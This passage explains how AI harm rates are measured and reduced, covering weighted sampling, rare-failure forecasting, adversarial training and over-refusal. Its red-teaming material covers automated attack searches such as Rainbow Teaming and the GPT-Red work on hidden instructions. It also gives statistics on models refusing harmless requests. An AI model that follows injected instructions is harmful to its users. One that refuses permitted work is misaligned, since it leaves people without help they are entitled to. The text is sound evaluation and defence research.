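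If an expert makes a hundred attempts and learns from each, they count as one trial in this calculation. A second trial starts again with a different person or a fresh random seed, and without what the first expert learned. Counting each message as a trial could inflate the evidence a hundredfold.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. When red-teaming studies compare rates that count tries differently, they do something similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single try has a 92% success rate if it gets 50 independent tries and any success counts.

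### A mixture of users

A rate for a whole application has to combine kinds of request that fail at very different rates. In this invented example, a chatbot receives three kinds:

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 requests overall | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 12% |
| Sensitive | 1% | 0.2% | 2.00 | 25% |
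| Hostile | 0.1% | 5% | 5.00 | 63% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.99 | 100% |

The overall failure rate is about 8 per 100,000 requests. Hostile users send one in a thousand requests but cause about 63% of the failures. Testing only hostile prompts would give a failure rate of 5%, more than 600 times the rate in use. Testing only ordinary requests would give a rate of 1 per 100,000 and miss seven of every eight failures.

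Suppose the same model is used on a site where 2% of requests are hostile, 1% are sensitive and 97% are ordinary. It now fails about 103 times per 100,000 requests, nearly 13 times as often as on the old site, although nobody has changed it. If the developer publishes only the overall rate, the new site's owner cannot predict this increase. The owner could predict it from the separate rates for the three groups, as long as requests within each group resembled those on the old site.

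### Oversampling and weighting back

A random sample of 10,000 requests from the original chatbot would contain only about ten hostile ones, and 45% of such samples would contain no failures of any kind. The tester can get a more precise estimate by testing more of the hostile requests and then reducing their weight in the total. This is stratified sampling:

estimated rate = Σ W · (failures / number tested)

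The sum runs over the three groups, and W is each group's share of real use. If 29 of 575 hostile requests fail, the rate in that group is about 5%. Multiplying by the group's share, 0.001, gives a contribution of about 5 per 100,000, however many hostile requests the tester chose to run.

With p as a group's true failure rate and n as the number tested, the variance of the estimate is:

Σ W² · p(1 − p) / n

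For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when n is proportional to W · √(p(1 − p)), a rule that *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934. For the invented chatbot:

| Kind of request | Number in a random sample | Number under the best allocation | Expected failures under the best allocation | Share of remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,890 | 8,247 | 0.08 | 82% |
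| Sensitive | 100 | 1,178 | 2.4 | 12% |
| Hostile | 10 | 575 | 29 | 6% |

The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, falls from 8.9 to 3.8 per 100,000. The tester would need more than five times as many prompts to get the same improvement from a random sample.

Ordinary requests still account for most of the remaining uncertainty, although they cause only an eighth of the failures. Their weight is almost 1, and the sample is too small to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000. In 92% of tests, no ordinary request will fail, so the estimate for that group will be zero. In most of the other 8%, a single failure will add 12 per 100,000 to the estimated total rate, which is more than the true total rate.

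The standard error of 3.8 is therefore too reassuring. If none of the 8,247 ordinary requests fails, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 36 per 100,000 by the rule of three, more than four times the true rate for the whole chatbot. Oversampling gives the tester a good estimate of failures on hostile and sensitive requests, but a good estimate for ordinary requests requires either a much larger sample or a better way to predict which of them are risky.

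Testing too many hostile prompts can make the overall estimate less precise. With 9,000 hostile requests and 500 of every other kind, the standard error would be 14 per 100,000, well above that of a plain random sample.

The best allocation also depends on the failure rates, which the tester doesn't yet know. A small pilot test or results from an earlier model can help estimate them. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes using a smaller model as a guide to where a larger one will make mistakes on exam questions. This cut the mean squared error to about 84% of the error under uniform sampling, while giving every group the same number of questions cut it to 91%. In the invented example, the best allocation cuts it to 18% because the groups' failure rates differ so much. The tester doesn't need exact rates there, since giving each group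 a third of the prompts would still produce a standard error of 5.5 per 100,000, much better than 8.9.

Pinterest uses oversampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, and weights each item by the inverse of that probability. In three policy areas, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one picked by views alone. Every item has some chance of selection, however low its risk score, because weighting can't account for violations that the system could never pick.

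In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score.

### When the weights are wrong

A poor risk score does fairly little harm. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score much worse at detecting violations, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. The weights corrected for the poor choice of items because each item's probability of selection was known exactly.

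Errors in the shares of use are worse, because they bias the estimate and adding test prompts won't correct the bias. Suppose the tester labels 2,000 random requests to the invented chatbot and finds two hostile ones. The estimated share is 0.1%, which is the true share, but the 95% range is about 0.01% to 0.36%. At a failure rate of 5%, hostile requests could cause from 0.6 to 18 failures per 100,000. This uncertainty is far larger than the standard error of 3.8, which is calculated as if the tester knew the shares exactly.

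Sorting a million requests with a classifier takes much less work than having a model answer them and a grader mark the answers, so each group's share of requests should come from a much larger sample than its failure rate. The classifier will make mistakes, but they don't bias the overall estimate if the tester uses the same classifier to count the groups and to pick test requests from them. A hostile request misclassified as ordinary then has the same chance of being tested as any other request in the ordinary group.

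The hostile requests in the test must also come from the application's own hostile users, because weighting can correct for the number of hostile prompts in a test but not for their difficulty. If the tester instead uses a red-teaming set on which the model fails 30% of the time, the weighted estimate rises from 8 to 33 per 100,000.

Grader errors also distort the measured rate, and when the harm is rare, most of the distortion comes from wrong flags, as with detectors for signs of mania. If the grader flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds about 10 per 100,000 to the measured rate, when the chatbot's true rate is only 8. Measuring such a small error rate would take tens of thousands of labelled replies. Having people read every flagged reply is easier, since the stratified test should produce only about 30. They would still need to check some unflagged replies for harm that the grader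 missed.

### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size, including a replay of past conversations. For a single known request, the tester can use the earlier oversampling method on *replies*. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often. They then estimated the original model's rate of harmful replies by weighting each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and dividing the sum of these weights by the total number of replies.

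Importance sampling can estimate a harmful reply's chance of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. Ordinary sampling would find a harmful reply in 500 tries only 5% of the time. Importance sampling requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling from the unaltered model and using more of the computing budget on partly written replies that look likely to end in the rare event.

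Both methods estimate h(x) for requests that the tester already has. The worst of the next million requests is probably not among them. Jones and colleagues try to predict how bad that request will be from the worst requests in a small test.

They convert each request's h into a score, ψ = −log(−log h), and assume that among the riskiest requests the share S with a score above ψ follows a straight line:

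log S(ψ) = a · ψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest h by the same proportion. In another invented example, the worst request in a hundred has an h of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, so the line predicts:

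| Number of requests | Exponent | Highest expected h |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

A tester who found no request that failed more often than once in 10,000 tries would expect a million requests to include one that fails about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest h among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the highest h among 90,000. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a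 simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Predicting too low is the more dangerous mistake, and their method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

To save computing power, most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the h values were much larger and so easier to predict. Angell and colleagues estimated h for complete replies, as marked by a grader. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, they closely predicted how likely the other 70% were to include one with an h above various thresholds.

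Both studies assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test and that only their number changes, but real attackers read about new methods and adapt. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular chatbot can receive billions of requests. They expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has checked whether it does.

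For the invented chatbot, the line could fail even if users never changed. Only one request in a thousand is hostile, so a random test of 100 has a 90% chance of including none, and a test of 1,000 still has a 37% chance. In a test with no hostile requests, the ten highest scores would all come from sensitive or ordinary requests, and a line through them would give no information about the hostile ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme cases. Forecasting each kind of request separately would help if the tester already knows the kinds.

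### What to report

When Kaur looked at nine public documents on leading models, she found only one result that gave both an exact number of failures and an exact total for a harm rate. Her own template for reporting a clean result has more than 20 entries. A reader can do most of the calculations above with six:

- **Source and selection of the prompts:** who wrote or sent them, how the tester chose them, and whether the choice depended on earlier models' failures.
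- **Unit counted:** a prompt, reply, conversation or whole attack campaign, with the number of tries for each prompt.
- **Failures:** the exact count in that unit, including zero.
- **Total:** the number tested in the same unit, with an estimate of how many are near-duplicates.
- **Bound:** the upper 95% limit, along with the failures, total and share of use for each group if the tester weighted the results.
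- **Use the claim covers:** the application, users and period, or a plain statement that the result does not apply to ordinary use, like the one OpenAI attaches to its challenging prompts.

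## Using the failures found to make a model more robust

A developer can use a collection of harmful replies to train the model to do better. Testers find prompts that make the model fail, and people or another model write a better reply to each one or choose the best of several drafts. The developer trains the model on those replies. Testers then attack it again with new prompts and send it ordinary requests to check whether the training has damaged anything. The developer uses what they find in the next round of training.

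The better reply does not have to be a refusal. When a user asks for a nastier letter to a landlord, a firm letter without threats is more useful than a lecture. Some developers leave the model as it is and train a separate classifier to catch bad messages and replies, but they follow the same steps.

### Why failures teach more than random examples

A model learns little from an example that it already handles well. Suppose it has only two possible replies to a prompt, one safe and one harmful, and gives the harmful one with probability h. Let z be the model's preference for the safe reply, measured as log((1 − h)/h). Training on the safe reply usually means adjusting z to reduce this loss:

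loss = −log(1 − h)

The slope of the loss with respect to z determines how strongly training pushes the model towards the safe reply, and its size is h. A prompt on which the model fails half the time therefore pushes it 5,000 times as hard as one on which it fails once in 10,000 tries. Similarly, reinforcement learning samples several replies and strengthens the better ones, so it learns nothing when all of them are equally good.

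Random requests rarely produce harmful replies. The invented chatbot in the last section would give about 8 harmful replies to 100,000 random requests, and 5,000 to the same number of hostile ones. But the formula covers only the prompt in the training set, and experiments have disagreed on whether what the model learns from that prompt carries over to others.

### What the first repairs achieved

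Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, repaired a classifier that detects offensive messages. The first version was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages they considered offensive but that the classifier passed as safe. They could score up to five points, with two tries for each. The researchers collected 1,000 successful attacks per round and retrained the classifier. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original and latest versions. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

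The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. A classifier trained on these messages had an F1 score of 41.8 out of 100 on held-out attacks from all three rounds, while the one trained on attacks scored 67.6. (F1 combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct.) If anything, this test was harder for the attack-trained classifier, because its earlier versions had missed every message from the second and third rounds. On offensive messages from the workers who were not trying to fool a classifier, the attack-trained classifier did worse, scoring 83.7 against the other's 88.0.

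The repair made the classifier somewhat worse on ordinary comments. On the Wikipedia set, the share of flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71%, while the share of offensive comments found rose only from 82% to 86%. Those figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless comments as before.

Three rounds of single messages also did not prepare the classifier for conversations. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is friendly on its own, but not as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?" When workers could add a line to an existing chat, their average score against the final version went back up to 2.89.

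The same laboratory, Facebook AI Research, then moved from a classifier to a chatbot. For a dataset called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, had crowdworkers hold 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and try to make them say something offensive. The researchers used 5,080 of the 5,784 conversations to train a new classifier, which served as a filter. Whenever it flagged the user's message or the chatbot's own draft, the chatbot changed the subject. People then judged the replies in 180 hostile conversations that the researchers had kept out of training:

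| Chatbot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% |
| Filter using Dinan's classifier | 78.2% |
| Filter using a stronger classifier and the older training data | 87.2% |
| The same, plus the new attacks on chatbots | 94.4% |

Failures fell from 45% to 5.6%, but most of that drop came from using a good filter, even one not trained on the new attacks. Training the filter on those attacks cut failures from 12.8% to 5.6%, removing more than half of those that remained. The test conversations were collected the same way as the training data, so they were a fairly easy test of how the filter handles unfamiliar attacks. Raters found the filtered chatbot about as engaging as the original, and in ordinary chat it changed the subject less often than many of the other filtered versions.

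In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) automated the attacks. Their program keeps a grid of 100 prompts, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. One language model rewrites a prompt to fit another cell of the grid, and a second model judges whether the new version draws a more harmful reply than the prompt already there. If it does, the new version replaces the old one. The resulting prompts are optimised adversarial inputs, though they read like something a person might write.

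The researchers ran the search 15 times against a small Llama 2 chat model. They trained the model on safe replies to the prompts from 12 runs and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The share of test prompts that drew an unsafe reply fell from 92% before training to 0.3% afterwards. When they ran the search again against the trained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

Both figures describe the repaired model, but the held-out prompts make it look more robust because the original search selected them for breaking the unrepaired model. The second search could look for whatever weaknesses remained. The relevant figure for someone worried about a determined attacker is therefore 39%, which is still a large improvement on 92%.

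### Attacks of a different kind

Repeating the search that found the failures is a fair test of a repaired model, but a real attacker may use a method the model was not trained against. Some of the evidence on such methods is encouraging. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a different automatic attack, and its success rate fell from 14% to zero after their repair. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two older models on one set of hostile prompts. Failures fell by 27.9% on that set and by 26.1% on a set not used in training, so nearly all of the modest gain carried over. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes training a model to recover when its reasoning starts badly. The resulting model was safer than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in all five tests that used attacks absent from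 its training.

Guard models, the classifiers that screen messages for a chatbot, have done much worse. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard model that did best on public test prompts classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts the researchers wrote themselves.

That gap is too wide to be chance, but there are at least two possible causes. The guard model may have been trained on some of the 1,300 public prompts. The new prompts were also harder, because they put a harmful request in a professional setting, while most of the public ones stated it openly. Either way, a buyer can learn very little from a high score on a published set about how the model will handle future attacks. The studies that found good transfer may have used new attacks that were more like the old ones.

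### The dispute over adversarial data

An older argument is about whether training a model on examples people wrote to fool it makes it better at the task in general, including on ordinary inputs, or only better at handling attempts to fool it. Researchers first tested this on language tasks unrelated to harm, where right answers are easier to agree on.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. Each worker saw the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions that the passage answered. Two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model (BERT in one group, ELECTRA in the other), and the third had no model to fool. The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each group and tested them on earlier trick questions and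 on 12 varied question sets.

The table shows how often one of these models, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer. The middle column is for a random sample of everything the BERT group wrote, whether or not it fooled BERT.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on any from that group | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
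| DROP, also written to fool a model | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ, on biomedicine | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA, on news stories | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA, on trivia | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but mostly worsened them on others. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 varied test sets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions written to fool it, and on six of those sets the difference was more than ten percentage points.

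The workers' choice of questions suggests why. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so people trying to fool it asked about them less. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", but only 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT did. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT gets little practice with a kind of question that ordinary readers often ask. The results in the middle column fit this explanation. Adding the failed attempts brought back some of the variety, and training on this mix worked better than training on the successful attacks alone on four of the five tests. A developer repairing a chatbot might therefore keep the failed attacks in the training set.

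Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when the collection goes on for longer. The model's task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Using only ten paragraphs, they collected 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds, in three ways. One group of workers had no model to fool, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set was about 1,000 sentences on the same paragraphs, written by experts who were not trying to fool a model.

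After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the best. After 20, the model trained on adversarial sentences aimed at a changing target model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. It was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. The model trained on sentences aimed at an unchanging target performed between the other two. Adversarial sentences were more varied and complex, and they contained fewer accidental clues to the answer. A model that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, could guess the answer 75.4% of the time for ordinary sentences and 69.7% for those aimed at the changing target. Each adversarial sentence also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

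The number of rounds explains only part of the disagreement, because the two studies also tested on different material. Kaushik and colleagues used unfamiliar subjects, while Wallace and colleagues used the ten paragraphs from training. The studies broadly agree about outside data. When Wallace and colleagues tried outside datasets, none of their three kinds of data gave a clear advantage, and the models did about as well as they had before any of the 20 rounds.

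The two studies also differ in how thoroughly the workers covered each passage. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 adversarial sentences per paragraph, while Kaushik's BERT set had about three questions per passage. When people write 700 sentences about one paragraph, they run out of easy tricks and start to cover most of what anyone could ask about it.

In the notation used for harm rates, the benefit of a repair in an application with input distribution P is:

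benefit = Σ P(x) · (h_before(x) − h_after(x))

Training on failures lowers h(x) for inputs like those in the training set. This reduces the total only if those inputs have some weight under P, and a rise in h(x) for other inputs can offset the reduction. A few rounds of attacks lower h(x) for a few unusual kinds of input. Many rounds against a changing model can cover much more, provided that the attackers try the same kinds of input as users. Ten paragraphs allow only a small range of inputs, and a general chatbot receives a vastly larger one.

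### Attackers that keep changing

Recent work has mostly replaced the crowdworkers with a second model that learns to attack while the first learns to defend, which makes hundreds of rounds practical. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), training against a changing attacker improved robustness by a further 17.33% over training against a fixed one. Wallace and colleagues found the same ranking with human attackers. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that a larger attacking model produced a more robust defender.

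OpenAI does this on a large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model that trains against a population of defenders, largely on malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. They took this approach because models quickly overfit to small collections of past attacks. OpenAI has used successively stronger attackers to train each production model since GPT-5.2. It reports better resistance to attacks held out from training, but considers the problem far from solved.

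In that system, the attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defender earns one only if it resists the attack and also finishes the user's original task. A defender that refused every request would therefore earn nothing, even though no attack on it would succeed.

All these results measure resistance to attack. There is much less evidence about harm in real conversations. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5. OpenAI estimates that the update's gains on hard mental-health cases mostly carried over to real traffic, which suggests that much of a fix can reach ordinary users. But those hard cases resembled problems that users bring to ChatGPT, and a professional attacker's prompts may not. Emotional reliance on GPT-5.4 looked better in simulation but worse in real use, a warning that gains in testing may not carry over.

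### Over-refusal

The easiest way for a model to fail less often on hostile prompts is to refuse more of everything. Xu and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they tried to build the filter's behaviour into the chatbot itself. They trained one version from scratch to change the subject whenever a conversation turned offensive. It changed the subject 0.4% of the time on polite conversations between crowdworkers and 97.2% of the time on conversations from Reddit.

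Researchers measure over-refusal with requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Two well-known sets of these requests are XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a language model classifies each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Both kinds of refusal count as over-refusal. If indirect refusals did not count, a model could avoid a bad score by giving polite replies that don't help.

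Current models refuse very few of the requests in XSTest, which has become too easy, as StrongReject did. In August 2026, Jordan gave several such sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed on it (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest and from 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set. Neither range measures how often these models refuse ordinary users, because both sets consist of requests chosen for being easy to refuse by mistake.

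People also disagree about which refusals are mistakes. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even when helping posed no separate danger. Pattison and Manuali regard this as a failure of moral reasoning, but a company that does not want its chatbot to decide which rules are unjust might regard it as caution.

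Developers can limit over-refusal by training on both attacks and harmless prompts that resemble them. Samvelyan and colleagues trained only on hostile prompts and saw a helpfulness score fall from 0.518 to 0.513. They thought adding ordinary helpful examples would probably prevent this loss. The defender in *Learning to Attack and Defend* complied with more of XSTest than models trained with two other methods, though one of those models resisted attacks better on two of the four sets of hostile prompts.

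### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose one in a thousand requests to a chatbot is hostile, and 5% of hostile requests get a harmful reply. A repair halves those failures but makes the chatbot refuse 0.5% of the harmless requests it used to answer. A million requests would include 1,000 hostile ones, which would produce 50 harmful replies without the repair. The repair would prevent 25 of those replies and cause the chatbot to refuse 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests.

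The model would wrongly refuse about 200 requests for each harmful reply prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Most developers would accept it if the 25 replies would have helped someone make a poison, but wrongly refusing 5,000 people would be hard to justify if the replies were crude jokes that the user had asked for.

With s as the hostile share of requests, f as the failure rate on them before the repair, and r as the added refusal rate, the repair is worthwhile when one harmful reply is at least this many times as bad as one wrongful refusal:

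2 · (1 − s) · r / (s · f)

The answer is very sensitive to who uses the chatbot, and to which requests the 0.5% refers to:

| Situation | Harmful replies prevented per million | Harmless requests newly refused per million | Refusals per harmful reply prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of requests hostile, 0.5% of all others refused | 25 | 4,995 | 200 |
| 0.1% hostile, 0.5% of sensitive requests refused and no ordinary ones | 25 | 50 | 2 |
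| 2% hostile, 0.5% of all others refused | 500 | 4,900 | 10 |

The first two rows describe the same chatbot with the same reported over-refusal rate, 0.5%. If the tester measured that rate on a set like XSTest, the second row is probably closer to the truth, because requests that sound dangerous make up only a small part of what people send (1% in this example). If the tester used a random sample of real requests, the first row is right. A report that gives "0.5% over-refusal" without naming the prompts leaves readers uncertain, by a factor of 100, about how many harmless requests are refused in ordinary use.

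An increase this small is also easy to miss. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used 214 prompts from XSTest. A model that refused 0.5% of such prompts would have a 34% chance of refusing none of the 214, and a model that refused none could still plausibly have a true refusal rate as high as 1.4%.

The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because attackers can try again. Cutting the success rate per try from 5% to 2.5% halves the chance of success for someone who tries once, but it lowers the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries only from 92% to 72%.

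Real repairs can block more harmless requests than the invented one. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra let through about half as many harmful requests as GPT-5.6 Sol but blocked an extra 3.7% of the harmless ones. If those harmless requests were chosen for sounding dangerous, the increase in blocked requests for ordinary users would be much smaller.

### Who bears the cost

Wrongful refusals affect some users more than others. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues found that "detoxifying" models, which meant training or filtering them to produce less toxic text, made them worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups.

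The toxicity classifiers are a likely cause, because they wrongly flag harmless text about gay people and harmless text in African American English. Xu and colleagues cite work that found the same bias against the dialect in widely used hate-speech datasets. A developer who uses such a classifier to filter training text, or to pick the better of two replies, trains the model to avoid the subject or the dialect along with the abuse.

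Training on collected attacks can worsen a classifier's tendency to flag harmless messages about protected groups. In a sample from the first round of Dinan's experiment, 25% of the attacks targeted a protected group, compared with 16% of the offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. The researchers balanced the attacks with harmless messages from small talk between strangers about their interests. A classifier trained on that mixture could easily learn to treat any mention of a religion or a minority as a sign that a message is offensive. Adding harmless messages about the same groups, and in the same dialects, would help prevent this.

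A model's overall refusal rate can stay low even if a repair makes it refuse harmless requests about one group far more often than others. Suppose 2% of harmless requests mention a minority group, and the repaired model refuses 10% of those and 0.3% of the rest. It refuses only about 0.5% of harmless requests overall, but those that mention the group are about 33 times as likely to be refused as the rest.
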